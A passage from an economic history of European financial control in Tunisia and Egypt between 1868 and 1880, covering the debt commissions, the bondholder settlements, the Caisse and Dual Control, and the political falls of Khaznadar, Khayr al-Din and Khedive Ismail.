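When the August coupon went unpaid, the Paris bondholders complained that the bey had stopped paying them and that other creditors were collecting the taxes he had promised them.

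### From one power to three

The French consul, Botmiliau, took up the bondholders' case, and on 4 April 1868 the bey approved a decree that put France in charge. A new commission would collect all of Tunisia's revenue and divide it between the creditors and the state. It would have eight members: a French finance inspector, a representative of the French residents, two delegates of the Paris bondholders, two delegates of the foreign merchants, and two Tunisians whom the bey would choose in agreement with the French consul. France could therefore expect to control four seats and influence two more.

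Britain and Italy refused to recognise the decree. A French commission would have decided whether the Paris bondholders or the local creditors had the better claim to the customs revenue, and the local creditors expected it to favour the bondholders. With British and Italian support, the bey dropped the decree. Botmiliau broke off relations on 24 April, but the bey continued to insist on an international commission.

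To get its way, France would have had to send an ultimatum and perhaps a fleet, and risk a quarrel with Britain and Italy. Its government was more worried about Prussia. On 6 May the French foreign minister denied wanting to exclude other countries' claims and invited Britain and Italy to discuss changes. At the end of the month the bey ratified the April decree to save French pride, on the understanding that the three powers would rewrite it. They took another year to agree on how to share the commission's seats. Meanwhile Italy obtained a treaty giving its subjects wide privileges, and a concession to work a lead mine.

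D'Estourelles de Constant suspects that Khaznadar and the British and Italian consuls planned the conversions to give Britain and Italy a say in Tunisia's finances. He offers little proof and admits that the local creditors may have thought of it themselves. They had an obvious motive, because the conversions turned loose bills into bonds backed by taxes.

### When the default and the commission began

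The bey defaulted in August 1867, when he missed his first payment, but some modern histories date the default to 1868. *Tunisia*, a country profile by the campaign group Debt Justice, dates it to 1869.

*Bankruptcy and Financial Control in Egypt* (2024) dates the commission to 1868, the year of the French decree, which never took effect in its original form. The bey signed the decree that created the three-power commission on 5 July 1869. The Foreign Office's collection of British diplomatic correspondence, *Establishment of a Commission for regulating the finances of the Regency*, accordingly covers 1868 to 1869. The French inspector took up his post in September 1869, and the commission and the creditors reached their settlement on 23 March 1870.

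### Who could block what

The Tunisian commission had two committees, and the settlement of 1870 added a council to collect the pledged taxes.

| Body | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Executive committee | Two Tunisians and one French inspector | Ran the finances; could refuse the bey's loans, treasury bills and concessions; supervised the council |
| Control committee | Two French, two British and two Italian members | Checked the executive committee's decisions and could veto them |
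| Council for the pledged revenues | One Tunisian, one French, one British and one Italian member, and one other European | Collected the pledged taxes and reported every quarter to the executive committee |

Khayr al-Din, also known as Hayreddin Pasha, who had warned against doubling the poll tax, presided over the executive committee that ran the finances. The French inspector was Victor Villet, who later exposed Erlanger's frauds. France had lost sole control but still held the committee's only European seat.

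Britain and Italy exercised their influence through the control committee, where their four members could outvote the two from France. The local creditors elected the four, and the Paris bondholders sent the two French members. D'Estourelles de Constant complains that the French among the local creditors had no representative, although they outnumbered all the others. That is hard to reconcile with Sabatini and Conte's description of these creditors, and he had a reason to argue that France had received too little.

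No Tunisian sat on the control committee, so the bey's side could not pass a financial reform without the creditors' consent. The creditors could not govern alone either, because the council that collected their money answered to the executive committee, which had a Tunisian majority. The control committee at first tried to treat the executive committee as its subordinate. The two sides settled the dispute by letting the creditors collect the pledged taxes under the executive committee's supervision.

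### The settlement of 1870

Nobody knew how much Tunisia owed. Villet told everyone with a claim on the government, from bankers to unpaid workmen and servants, to present their papers by a deadline or lose their rights. Their claims came to 55 million francs. The conversion bonds added 40 million and the Paris bonds 66 million, which made 161 million francs (about £6.4 million) before unpaid interest. The annual interest was 19.5 million francs, and the government's total revenue was 13 million at most.

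Another estimate, from December 1869, put the debt at 121.6 million francs. The difference between the estimates probably reflects false or inflated claims, since d'Estourelles de Constant calls many of the demands from holders of the floating debt pure fantasy. The commission first proposed reducing the 121.6 million to 56 million and lowering the interest in stages. Local bankers and bondholders refused and demanded guarantees.

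The final agreement recognised a single debt of 125 million francs at 5 per cent, which cost 6.25 million a year. The 56 million debt in the first plan would have cost 2.8 million at the same rate, so the creditors got more than twice as much each year by refusing it. They still gave up about two-thirds of the interest they had claimed.

The creditors exchanged their old papers for new 500-franc bonds and received no cash. The terms favoured the Paris bondholders, who received one new bond for each old one and so kept their principal, though the annual coupon on each bond fell from 35 francs to 25. The commission sorted the floating debt into four classes. Creditors in the best class received one new bond for every 500 francs they claimed. Those in the other classes needed claims of 715, 1,250 or 2,500 francs for each bond, so the worst class kept 20 per cent of what it had claimed. If the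 Paris bondholders kept their full 66 million francs, about 59 million remained for the other creditors, who had claimed 95 million and so kept 62 per cent on average.

Some speculators did well despite these cuts. Holders from the fourth conversion received 51 new bonds for every 60 old ones. If the two kinds of bond had the same face value, a buyer who had paid 18 francs for a claim of 100 francs now had a claim of 85. The new bonds first sold for about 130 francs, or 26 per cent of face value, so his claim was worth about 22 francs, some 4 francs more than he had paid. An investor who had paid 480 francs for a Paris bond in 1863 also had a new bond worth 130 francs, but he had lost almost three-quarters of his money.

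### What was left for the government

The bey handed over 26 revenues, including customs, stamp duty, the tobacco monopoly, taxes on olive trees and the land tax of several provinces. The negotiators expected them to bring in about 6.5 million francs a year, enough for the interest and 250,000 francs of running costs. That left the government with the other 6.5 million francs (£260,000) of the 13 million. D'Estourelles de Constant also gives an estimate of 7 million for the government's share, but doubts that it could collect that much.

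The creditors had chosen the taxes that were easiest to collect, such as customs duties, which officers could take at the port. The government was left mainly with the poll tax and the taxes that nomads and provincial farmers paid in kind, and it often had to send armed expeditions to collect them. The poll tax was now 45 piastres, a quarter more than before the revolt of 1864.

The government also carried the risk of a bad year. If the pledged revenues brought in less than 6.5 million francs, it had to make up the difference from its own share. If they brought in more, the surplus went to paying off bonds. In millions of francs, with P for the pledged revenues and R for the rest, the government could spend:

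R − (6.5 − P) if P was below 6.5, and R if it was not.

Suppose a drought reduced both P and R from 6.5 million to 4.5 million. The government would owe the creditors 2 million and keep 2.5 million. Total revenue would have fallen by 31 per cent, but the government's income by 62 per cent. In a good year, with both at 8 million, the government would keep 8 million and the creditors would use their extra 1.5 million to redeem bonds. This would reduce Tunisia's debt but would not help the government save for the next drought.

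The government had to use its share to pay the bey, his many relatives, ministers and officials, and to maintain roads, ports and public buildings. D'Estourelles de Constant thought the bey deserved strict limits on his spending, but still compared the arrangement to the story of a mare that starved before it could learn to live without food.

### Two years of quarrels

The settlement did not immediately restore confidence in Tunisian bonds. Investors still wanted their missed coupon payments, and British, French and Italian diplomats disagreed about how much Tunisia owed. France then went to war with Prussia in the summer of 1870 and lost.

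Italy took advantage of the French defeat. An Italian subject had demanded a large indemnity from the bey, and the Italian consul, Pinna, used the case to insist that Italian property in Tunisia be exempt from tax and closed to the bey's officials. The commission protested that it could not work on those terms. In January 1871 Pinna broke off relations, and Italy prepared to send a fleet.

The British consul, Richard Wood, had helped defeat the French plan in 1868, but he now supported the commission against Italy. Italy already held Sicily, and Britain did not want it to control both sides of the channel between Sicily and Tunisia, on the sea route to the East. British and Ottoman diplomats backed the French protest, and the fleet did not sail. Arbitrators, most of them Italian, then reduced the indemnity to a very small sum.

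France had accepted a three-power commission against its will, but d'Estourelles de Constant concludes that the commission protected French interests when France was too weak to protect them itself. He reckons that it delayed a foreign occupation by ten years. It could do this because each power had creditors in Tunisia and wanted to keep the other two from taking the country.

The commission had less success with money. The pledged revenues at first brought in less than half of what the creditors expected, so the government owed them more than 3 million francs from its own share. The government showed them that its treasury was empty, and in January 1872 the control committee resigned. Regular operations began only in March 1872, but the council must have collected some taxes before then, because the quarrel was about how little they had produced.

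Botmiliau had written before the war that the commission was a last attempt to save Tunisia, and that France might have to occupy the country if it failed. In December 1871 he told Paris that he no longer thought occupation could be avoided, but in June 1873 he reported that matters had clearly improved. His earlier warnings show that at least one French official saw occupation as the alternative to financial control a decade before French troops arrived.

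Bond prices support his later view. By then the new bonds had risen from 130 francs to 220, so their yield had fallen from 19 per cent (25/130) to 11 per cent (25/220).

### The fall of Khaznadar

This recovery began while Khaznadar was still prime minister and doing his best to obstruct the commission. According to d'Estourelles de Constant, Khaznadar's son robbed the caravans that brought tax money to Tunis. Khaznadar kept granting concessions to European adventurers and hid the concessions from the executive committee, which had the right to refuse them.

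These concessions could cost the state heavily even if nobody used them. A European would obtain a mine or an estate for little or nothing, with a tax exemption, and might put up a hut and hire a few labourers. He would then stop work, blame the country's lack of security, and demand perhaps a million francs in compensation for lost profits. The bey usually paid. The committee eventually declared void every concession it had not approved, but it could enforce this rule only against the deals it discovered.

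Villet collected proof of Khaznadar's thefts and gave it to the bey, who ignored it for years. The bey changed his mind only when his young favourite, Mustapha ben Ismail, turned against Khaznadar and read Villet's reports aloud to the bey. In October 1873, the bey dismissed Khaznadar, who had been in office for 36 years. A special court ordered the former minister to repay 30 million francs, but his supporters had the sum reduced, and he gave up only some land and 100,000 francs.

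### Khayr al-Din's ministry, 1873 to 1877

Khayr al-Din succeeded Khaznadar and remained president of the executive committee. He now led both the government and the committee that restrained its spending, which removed one of the main causes of conflict. His reforms raised revenue for the first time since 1870, and the creditors received their payments on time. D'Estourelles de Constant describes strict order in the finances, safer roads and a population returning to work.

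After struggling for four years with a hostile prime minister, the commission got better results under one who wanted it to succeed. His reforms were only part of the reason, since bond prices had risen before he took office and Khaznadar's departure alone must have saved the treasury a good deal.

The rules limited the bey's borrowing but did not stop foreign investment. British investors put money into railways and other companies, and in August 1873 they founded the London Bank of Tunis, which had the right to issue paper money. By 1876 most of these ventures had gone bankrupt or passed into French hands. In 1874 a British company won the concession for a railway from Tunis to Algeria, but it did not start work within a year. Khayr al-Din's government cancelled the concession, and a French company received it in May 1876. France was thus gaining influence through private companies while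 the commission still divided power among three countries.

In January 1876, three months after the Ottoman default, the Tunis correspondent of The Times praised the commission as "an excellent institution". He wrote that "we pay our coupons regularly", unlike the government in Constantinople, and recommended the same system for Egypt. The newspaper attributed the system's success to the use of tax revenue to pay interest and the ban on new loans without the commission's consent. Both were good reasons for a bondholder to approve of the commission, but they did not show whether the Tunisian government had enough revenue left to run the country.

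### What the bey still controlled

The commission had taken the bey's customs, half his revenue and his right to borrow or grant concessions without permission, but he kept his throne, his soldiers and his power to appoint and dismiss ministers. Although the system worked best under Khayr al-Din, the commission had no troops of its own and no means of keeping him in office.

Khayr al-Din lost the bey's favour after war broke out between Russia and the Ottoman Empire in 1877. The sultan asked Tunisia for soldiers, and Khayr al-Din, who was loyal to him, agreed. The government assembled its 4,000 men so slowly that the war ended before they could sail. To satisfy the sultan in the meantime, Khayr al-Din raised money by public subscription, and much of what the country had saved since 1873 went to Constantinople.

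The harvest of 1877 failed. The settlement hurt the government most in such years, because the government had to support the creditors' revenues as well as its own. Khayr al-Din cut the pensions of the bey's relatives, who joined his other enemies at court. The British and Italian consuls already opposed him because of his ties to France, and the French consul would not fight hard for a minister who was helping the sultan. The bey began to fear for his own allowance. On 21 July 1877 Khayr al-Din fell from power, and Tunisian bonds dropped in Paris.

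He later moved to Constantinople, where the sultan made him grand vizier. In Tunis, an elderly courtier close to Wood was prime minister for a year. In September 1878 the bey gave the post to Mustapha ben Ismail, mainly out of affection for him.

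## How European control of Egypt's revenue widened, 1876 to 1880

In Egypt the creditors and their governments gained new powers almost every year, whereas Tunisia's creditors fixed their powers in a single settlement in 1870 and gained few new ones afterwards. At the end of 1875 no foreign official even had the right to see the khedive's accounts. By March 1879 an Englishman ran the finance ministry and a Frenchman ran public works, and the two could veto any measure put to the cabinet.

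### Cave's inquiry and the French reply

In October 1875, Ismail requested two British officials to work under his finance minister. The British government sent Stephen Cave first, saying it could not define the officials' posts by letter. Bay (2024), in *Mısır’da İflas ve Finansal Kontrol*, treats this explanation as a pretext for gathering information about a country on the route to India.

Ismail hesitated to show Cave his accounts because other governments would then want to see them too, and might put an international commission over his finances. He also feared that the sultan would use this as an excuse to take back Egypt's autonomy. He gave way because European bankers would not lend until they had seen Cave's findings. This gave Britain information about Egypt's finances, but no authority over them yet. Much of what Ismail had feared happened within four years.

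France sent an envoy of its own, Maxime Outrey, a former consul-general in Egypt. In January 1876 Outrey told Ismail that Britain meant to take over Egypt and pressed him to borrow from French bankers. One French group offered £12 million in return for a thirty-year lease of the railways, the telegraphs and the port of Alexandria. Ismail asked Paris to recall Outrey for his threatening language, but the French government supported Outrey.

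Cave wanted instead to combine all of Egypt's debts into one loan at 6 per cent and to set up a control department staffed by British officials. The department would have full control of the taxes set aside for the loan, and the khedive could not borrow without its consent. Ismail was so short of cash that he did not object. The French foreign minister, the Duc Decazes, objected because he thought that Britain would end up governing Egypt. On 14 February he proposed a joint commission of France, Britain and Italy, modelled on the one in Tunisia.

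The British government turned this down. According to Bay, it did not want to be one authority among several. It also refused to support a British loan, although Cave warned that Britain would lose influence if Ismail found the money elsewhere. Within days of the report's publication in April, Ismail defaulted on his treasury bonds. Paris banks held much of Egypt's short-term debt, while London houses held almost all of its long-term bonds, so the default hurt French lenders first, and the French government led the response.

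### The Caisse

Before the default, Ismail had discussed a national bank under three European commissioners. France and Italy agreed to choose one each, but the British foreign secretary, Lord Derby, declined to interfere in Egypt's internal affairs. Ismail created the Caisse, a revised form of the plan, on 2 May 1876. The French, Austrian and Italian governments nominated its first commissioners, and Britain again refused to name anyone.

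Tunçer (2021), in *Foreign Debt and Colonization in Egypt and Tunisia (1862–82)*, lists the revenues that Ismail assigned to the Caisse: the taxes of Cairo, Alexandria and several provinces, the salt and tobacco taxes, and customs duties. Local officials had to pay this money to the Caisse's commissioners instead of the treasury. The government also promised not to change the assigned taxes or take out a new loan without the commissioners' consent.

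The creditors now had custody of the money and could veto new debt, but they did not yet have a say in how Egyptian officials raised the taxes or how the government spent the rest of its income.

The decree of 7 May merged Egypt's debts into a single debt of £91 million. This especially angered British bondholders, because it pooled the loans Ismail had taken out in the 1860s, before he was in serious financial trouble, with treasury bonds he had just failed to pay, and even gave the holders of those bonds a bonus. The settlement suited French creditors, but it could not last while British investors held most of the long-term debt.

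### The Goschen-Joubert settlement

In July 1876 the Corporation of Foreign Bondholders, which represented British investors, asked George Goschen, whose former firm had handled some of Egypt's early loans, to negotiate for them. He went to Egypt in October with Edmond Joubert, a director of the Banque de Paris et des Pays-Bas, who represented the French creditors. Ismail accepted their terms in a decree of 18 November. They divided the debt as follows, on the figures in *Modern Egypt*:

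| Part of the debt | Amount (£m) | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Unified debt | 59.0 | 6 per cent interest and 1 per cent for repayment |
| Preference stock | 17.0 | 5 per cent interest, paid from the railways and the port of Alexandria |
| Debts on the khedive's estates | 8.8 | Separate settlement |
| Loans of 1864, 1865 and 1867 | 4.3 | Separate settlement |
| **Total** | **89.1** | |

The fall in the unified debt from £91 million to £59 million gave Egypt little relief, because Goschen and Joubert had mostly moved debts between headings. Egypt still owed £89 million in total. The unified debt alone cost 7 per cent of £59 million, or £4.13 million a year.

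The administrative changes mattered more than the financial ones. Under the Dual Control, a British controller-general would supervise all of Egypt's revenue and a French one its spending. This arrangement covered more than the Caisse did, because it included the money left to the government as well as the money pledged to creditors. A separate board of two Englishmen, one Frenchman and two Egyptians took over the railways and the port of Alexandria. Europeans, who held the majority, now managed a state business directly.

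The decree also required the Caisse to remain in place until Egypt had repaid the whole debt. Officials who collected pledged taxes needed a receipt signed by a commissioner to discharge their duty.

Ismail soon tested this rule by ordering the customs director at Suez to send the port's customs money to the palace. The director refused because this was now illegal, and Ismail exiled him to a remote part of Sudan. The commissioners noticed that customs receipts at Suez had fallen and that the port had a new director. They asked for the previous one, and Ismail's government produced him after some months of angry letters. The case shows that Egyptian officials risked severe punishment for obeying the decree.

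The British government still would not take responsibility for the British appointments, though it told Ismail that it had no objection to them. Goschen, a private negotiator, chose Evelyn Baring, later Lord Cromer, as the British member of the Caisse. Baring reached Cairo in March 1877. His book *Modern Egypt* gives a detailed account of the next three years and quotes many diplomatic dispatches, but he was also defending his own work.

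### Why the accounts mattered

The settlement assumed a revenue of £10.5 million a year. Goschen and Joubert had found false accounts and hidden sources of income, and they could not tell how much Egypt really collected. Ismail's finance minister, Ismail Sadiq, boasted that he had once raised £15 million in a year. Ismail exiled him in November 1876, and Cromer had no doubt that he was murdered on the way up the Nile.

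The railway accounts, for example, overstated income. Goschen counted on £900,000 a year in net receipts, but £300,000 of that did not exist. The railway's books charged the government for moving its own troops. The khedive's relatives and friends also ordered special trains and signed papers charging the cost to him, which the clerks entered as income although nobody ever paid.

One per cent of the unified debt was £590,000 a year, so overestimating annual revenue by that amount made an extra percentage point of interest look affordable. Whoever estimated the revenue therefore did much to determine the interest rate. By January 1880 European officials had lowered the estimate to £8.56 million, a reduction from Goschen's figure equal to more than 3 percentage points of interest on the unified debt.

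Control of the accounts was therefore valuable in itself. Gerald Fitzgerald, a British official, took charge of the accounts department and built a working system of records. He had no power to set taxes, but Ismail could no longer count on being the only person who knew what the state received, and a minister who asked for money could expect a European to check his figures. Cromer thought none of the later reforms would have been possible without Fitzgerald's work.

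### How one creditor could sue the state

The mixed courts also gave foreigners power over the government. Ismail and the powers had agreed to them in 1875 to replace a system in which consuls pressed their countrymen's claims. A foreigner could now sue the government, or the estates of the khedive and his family, if an official act violated his established rights. European judges sat on the courts, so Ismail could not order them to dismiss a case.

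The Caisse could also sue the government. Its commissioners took ordinary decisions by majority, but Tunçer notes that any one of them could sue on his own initiative. If the government cut a pledged tax with the agreement of three commissioners, the fourth could still sue, so ministers had to satisfy all four to avoid the risk of a lawsuit.

These rights protected each creditor but made it harder to settle with all of them. Suppose ten creditors are each owed £100 and the government has only £800. If all ten accept a reduction, each gets £80. If one refuses, sues and collects his full £100, the other nine share £700 and get about £78 each. If five do this, the other five get £60 each. Each creditor would therefore do better by staying out of a general settlement, even though all of them would like one.

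Many creditors won their cases but went unpaid because the government said it had no money. Some suppliers' claims sold for half their value. In August 1877 Lord Vivian, the British consul-general, warned the government that a mass of unpaid judgments would lead the powers that had helped set up the courts to intervene. Germany had lent little to Egypt but, as Vivian had predicted, it complained that Ismail was defying a court that Germany had helped create, and Bismarck proposed that all the powers act together.

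The only solution was a law that bound every creditor to a settlement and barred the courts from hearing anyone who rejected it. Because the courts were based on an international agreement, Egypt could not pass such a law alone. The powers had to consent, so each of them could delay a reduction in Egypt's debt.

### Collecting the coupon, 1877 and 1878

The settlement of 1876 was failing in its first year. The government had expected the taxes pledged to the unified debt to bring in £4.8 million, but they brought in £3.3 million in the year to July 1877. The government paid the creditors their interest by collecting taxes early and leaving other people unpaid.

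Ismail admitted to Vivian that his officials were collecting taxes nine months ahead, and in some places a year. Since the interest fell due soon after the harvest, peasants had to sell their grain at once, when prices were low. Government employees went without pay for months. The commissioners of the Caisse paid their cashiers out of their private money so that hungry clerks would not be handling large sums.

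Meanwhile the government was spending £1.58 million to buy back bonds. Because the bonds were cheap, this cancelled £3.11 million of debt. The government funded the purchases by leaving its clerks and suppliers unpaid, in effect borrowing from them without their consent, and *Modern Egypt* reports that these arrears added at least as much debt as the buybacks cancelled.

In 1877 the Nile flood was too low to water much of the land, and in 1878 there was famine in Upper Egypt. Sir Alexander Baird, a regular visitor whom the government asked to help with relief, described women and children begging from village to village and people eating refuse from the streets. Nobody knows how many died. The official registers recorded no deaths from starvation, but Baird was sure that bad food had caused many of the deaths from dysentery and other diseases.

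The next coupon on the unified debt, about £2 million, was due on 1 May 1878. On 31 March the Caisse had only £500,000. Cromer writes that he and his fellow commissioners would have preferred a default, and discussed a protest against payment, because the rest could be raised only by collecting taxes in advance. His account is self-serving, since he represented the bondholders, but it is also consistent with their interests, because collecting the peasants' taxes in advance in 1878 would leave less to collect in 1879.

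The French government believed, with some reason, that Ismail could pay if he wanted to. In December 1876 Vivian himself could not explain what had happened to the £4 million from the canal shares, a £5 million French advance and nearly a year's revenue. Many French investors thought the khedive had a secret hoard, though nobody ever found one.

In April 1878 France asked Britain to help press Egypt for payment. Britain agreed, although for decades it had told investors that they lent abroad at their own risk. Cromer explains the change by the coming Congress of Berlin, where the powers were to settle the outcome of the Russo-Turkish War and Britain needed French goodwill. Egyptian taxpayers were therefore pressed that spring for diplomatic as well as financial reasons.

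Ismail sent two notoriously harsh officials into the provinces with a party of moneylenders, who bought the peasants' crops before the harvest. Baird confirmed cases in which peasants sold grain for 50 piastres an ardeb (about 198 litres) and delivered it a month later, when scarcity had raised the price to 120. The last of the money reached the Caisse a few hours before the deadline. Some of the coins were still strung together because women had worn them as jewellery.

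### The Commission of Inquiry

The commissioners of the Caisse had been asking for a full inquiry since January 1878. Ismail offered one limited to his revenue. This might have shown that he could not pay 6 per cent, but not what he had done with the money. He tried to recruit Charles Gordon for it, the British officer who governed Sudan for him and who was highly respected in Britain but knew nothing about finance. The commissioners refused to take part in a partial inquiry, and Gordon withdrew. On 4 April Ismail gave way and appointed a commission with power to investigate everything.

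Ferdinand de Lesseps was its president in name and left within weeks. Sir Charles Rivers Wilson, a British treasury official, did the work with the Egyptian minister Riaz Pasha and the four commissioners of the Caisse, who by now included Cromer. The Caisse's foreign commissioners had begun by receiving customs money, but as members of the commission they could now summon Egyptian officials, including ministers, to answer questions. When Sherif Pasha, the minister of justice and the leading man in Egypt after the khedive, offered to reply only in writing, the commission insisted that he appear in person, and he resigned instead.

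They found that tax laws existed but that hardly anyone followed them. Village headmen obeyed governors, governors obeyed inspectors, and inspectors acted on what they called "superior order", which could be a spoken instruction from the palace. Farm labourers who had no profession still paid a tax on professions. An official explained that they were free to take up a profession, and that exempting them would be unfair to those who had one.

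Some of the state's borrowing took the form of grain sales. The government would sell a merchant grain it did not have and take the money at once. When delivery fell due, it bought the grain back at 25 per cent more, paying with treasury bills at 18 or 20 per cent interest. If it received £100, it owed £125 within months and, at 20 per cent, £150 a year later. In another case, it settled a debt of £72,000 by giving a bank £230,000 of unified bonds, which carried interest of £13,800 a year, or 19 per cent of the settled debt.

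The commission counted £6.3 million of unpaid claims. The expected deficits for 1878 and 1879 brought the new floating debt to £9.2 million, less than two years after a settlement meant to end the problem.

The commission's members concluded that a lower interest rate would not be enough, because any budget would be worthless if the khedive, Ismail, could spend the money on something else. They therefore demanded that he govern through responsible ministers, live on a fixed allowance and hand his family's estates to the state. The family held 916,000 acres, about a fifth of Egypt's farmland, and had already mortgaged more than half of it. Ismail offered 289,000 of the unmortgaged acres but wanted to keep the best land, while the commission insisted on all of it.

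A good deal of this would have helped ordinary Egyptians, who had no protection against the khedive's orders. It also suited the bondholders, and the two aims were hard to separate. European control had widened from the debt to the budget, and controlling the budget required limits on the khedive's power. The commission therefore had a financial reason for changing Egypt's constitution.

### The European ministers

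Ismail accepted the demands in August 1878 and asked Nubar Pasha to form a government. Rivers Wilson became finance minister, and Ernest de Blignières, the French member of the Caisse, became minister of public works. As ministers, they could give orders to Egyptian officials, which the controllers could hardly do. An Egyptian, an Englishman and a Frenchman took charge of Ismail's family estates, which served as security for a new Rothschild loan of £8.5 million.

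The new ministers continued Ismail's practice of borrowing to pay interest on existing debt, though at a lower rate of interest. In November 1878 they took £1.26 million from the Rothschild loan to pay interest on the unified debt.

Nubar, an Armenian Christian who spoke no Arabic, kept Khedive Ismail out of cabinet meetings, with Wilson's support. Vivian thought this a mistake, since Egyptians were used to obeying Ismail and hardly knew his ministers. The British and French governments warned Ismail that they would hold him responsible if the experiment failed. He answered that in a constitutional government the ministers were responsible, not the head of state. Vivian also suspected him of encouraging opposition in the Chamber of Notables, an assembly of leading landowners that Ismail had created in 1866 and largely ignored.

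### The officers' protest of February 1879

To save money, the ministers put many army officers on half pay without first paying all the salaries they were owed. Many officers and their families had nothing to live on. The war minister then summoned about 2,000 of them to Cairo to collect part of their arrears and hand in their weapons. About 500 others were already there. The city's garrison had only 2,600 soldiers, many of whom sympathised with the officers.

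On 18 February armed officers dragged Nubar and Wilson from their carriages and shut them in the finance ministry. Ismail drove there with Vivian and promised to meet the officers' legitimate demands. When some officers still refused to leave, he called in troops, who fired into the air. A few people were wounded, including Ismail's chamberlain, who was standing beside him.

The next day Ismail said he could not guarantee public order unless Nubar resigned and he himself had a share in the government. Nubar could not guarantee order either, and he resigned. The Rothschilds advanced £400,000, and the officers got their money.

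Many people at the time believed that Ismail had planned the protest. *Modern Egypt* admits that nobody could prove it, but holds him morally responsible because he had made his dislike of the ministers so plain. He gained more than anyone from the protest, but he also ran a real risk in facing the crowd, and men left penniless by a government decision needed no encouragement from the palace. The protest had consequences beyond his quarrel with Nubar, because the soldiers had learned that they could bring down a government.

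In March, Britain and France gave up on Nubar but demanded that Ismail stay away from the cabinet, that his son Tewfik preside over it, and that the two European ministers have a veto. Ismail agreed, which on paper gave Europeans the widest power they held in Egypt before the occupation.

### The notables' plan

It lasted less than a month. A payment of £240,000 on the 1864 loan fell due on 1 April, and the Caisse was £196,000 short. Wilson drafted a decree to postpone payment until May. Ismail objected that this amounted to declaring Egypt bankrupt, but signed it.

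The Commission of Inquiry's final report, signed on 8 April, found that Egypt could not pay its debts and proposed temporarily cutting the interest on the unified debt from 6 to 5 per cent. It also proposed ending the muqabala, the prepaid cut in land tax, and raising the tax on the lightly taxed estates of the rich. These estates paid an average of 30 piastres an acre, while most other farmland paid 116. In return, the commission would abolish the poll tax and other small taxes worth about £400,000 a year, most of which fell on the poor.

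On 7 April, the day before the commissioners signed, Ismail dismissed Wilson and de Blignières. Sherif Pasha formed a cabinet of Egyptians only. On 23 April the government published a rival debt plan that Ismail had prepared with the Chamber of Notables. The two plans differed less on interest than on revenue and power:

| | Commission of Inquiry | Khedive and notables |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue expected in 1879 | £9.07 million | £9.84 million |
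| Interest on the unified debt | 5 per cent for the time being | 5 per cent, with hopes of more later |
| Fixed allowance for the khedive | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Privileges of large landowners | Reduced | Kept |

Cromer dismissed the notables' plan as a device for restoring Ismail's personal power and protecting the rich. He was hardly impartial, since he had helped to write the rival plan and had just lost the argument. But the landowners in the Chamber had a direct interest in keeping their taxes low, and the plan's revenue estimate was far too high; the controllers assumed £1.3 million less in their budget for 1880.

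The notables also had a fair complaint, because they had bought a tax reduction from the state, often under compulsion, and the commission wanted to cancel it while continuing to pay foreign bondholders. Both plans offered the bondholders 5 per cent interest, so the rate cannot have been their main objection. They stood to lose the European finance minister who would ensure that they were paid.

The new government's early results were poor. It sent a war minister with a reputation as a brutal tax collector into the Delta. The British vice-consul at Zagazig reported that peasants with no crops left to sell were borrowing at 4 or 5 per cent a month to avoid a whipping, while the great landowners paid when they pleased. The commissioners of the Caisse sued the government in the mixed courts.

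### The removal of Ismail

The dismissal of the two ministers was an insult to Britain and France, but Cromer concedes that it broke no definite promise. The British foreign secretary, Lord Salisbury, therefore began with a warning. Ismail had his senior officers swear to resist his enemies, and he enlarged the army, but its soldiers came from the same villages he was taxing so heavily. By late April British diplomats doubted that the soldiers would fight for him.

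Germany then declared that the decree of 22 April, which put the notables' plan into effect, violated the agreement that had created the mixed courts, because Egypt had changed its creditors' rights unilaterally. The other great powers joined the protest. The dispute had begun over two ministers' jobs, but it now involved an alleged breach of an international agreement, to which every signatory could object.

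On 19 June Britain and France formally advised Ismail to abdicate. They offered him a pension and the succession of Tewfik if he went quietly. If he refused, they would go to the sultan, and he might lose both. Ismail appealed to the sultan and paid bribes in Constantinople. The sultan disliked Europeans removing one of his governors, but he disliked even more that they might do it without him. On 26 June he sent a telegram addressed to "the ex-Khedive Ismail Pasha", and another that appointed Tewfik. Ismail left for Naples four days later.

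Britain and France had been able to remove Ismail without landing troops because Egypt was still legally an Ottoman province, he could not rely on his army, and no great power was willing to protect him.

The sultan tried to recover some power by cancelling the firman of 1873, for which Ismail had paid so much. Britain and France made him keep the rule of succession from father to son and Egypt's right to make trade agreements. But the new firman limited the peacetime army to 18,000 men and took away the khedive's right to borrow abroad. Salisbury welcomed the ban on loans, since Egypt could not bear any more debt.

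### The controllers return

Tewfik brought back the Dual Control in the autumn of 1879, with Cromer and de Blignières as controllers. They could investigate anything and speak in the cabinet, but they had no vote and gave no orders. They were deliberately given less formal power than the earlier European ministers, who had held a veto. Cromer thought the controllers should "pull the strings behind the scenes" and let Egyptian ministers take the decisions in public.

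The two new controllers were in one respect stronger than those of 1876, because Egypt could not dismiss them without the consent of Britain and France. In 1882 the British prime minister, William Gladstone, argued that this change had turned a financial control into a political one. He had a party motive, since his Conservative opponents had made the arrangement, but advisers whom the government could not dismiss did have a good deal of power, even without a vote.

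The controllers used this power partly against the bondholders. When the November coupon fell due, the Caisse had only £1.15 million of the £1.99 million needed. The controllers told the government not to borrow or collect taxes early, and the bondholders received interest at 4 per cent instead of 6. Bond prices later rose when the controllers proposed making the 4 per cent rate permanent. Investors seem to have preferred a lower rate that Egypt could pay.

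In January 1880 the government abolished the poll tax and two dozen small taxes, and ended the muqabala. It also gave each taxpayer a written statement of what he owed and when. Cromer thought this the most useful reform, because a peasant who did not know what he owed could not tell when a collector was cheating him. The records that let Europeans supervise the treasury thus also gave villagers some protection. That summer British consuls reported that village moneylenders had halved their rates and that officials were using the whip much less. The consuls may have exaggerated because their government wanted good news, but lower taxes and fixed payment dates would have had such effects.

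### The Law of Liquidation

A final settlement still had to bind creditors who could go to the mixed courts. In the spring of 1880 Tewfik appointed a Commission of Liquidation, with Wilson as president and British, French, Austrian, Italian and German members. The great powers promised in advance to accept its decisions. Creditors then had no incentive to hold out, since they could no longer expect a court to give them better terms. Cromer and de Blignières stayed outside the commission so that they could argue for the Egyptian government.

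The law of 17 July 1880 set the interest on the unified debt at 4 per cent. It divided Egypt's expected revenue of about E£8.36 million (an Egyptian pound was worth slightly more than a British one) in two. The assigned revenue, about E£3.46 million, went to the Caisse for the creditors, and the unassigned revenue, about E£4.90 million, went to the government. The commissioners of the Caisse became the bondholders' legal representatives and kept their right to sue.

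On these figures the creditors received 41 per cent of the revenue, yet some accounts say that they received half. The answer depends on what one counts:

| Money counted | E£ million | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned revenue only | 3.46 | 41% |
| Everything above the fixed limit on administrative spending | 3.84 | 46% |
| Assigned revenue and the sultan's tribute | 4.13 | 49% |

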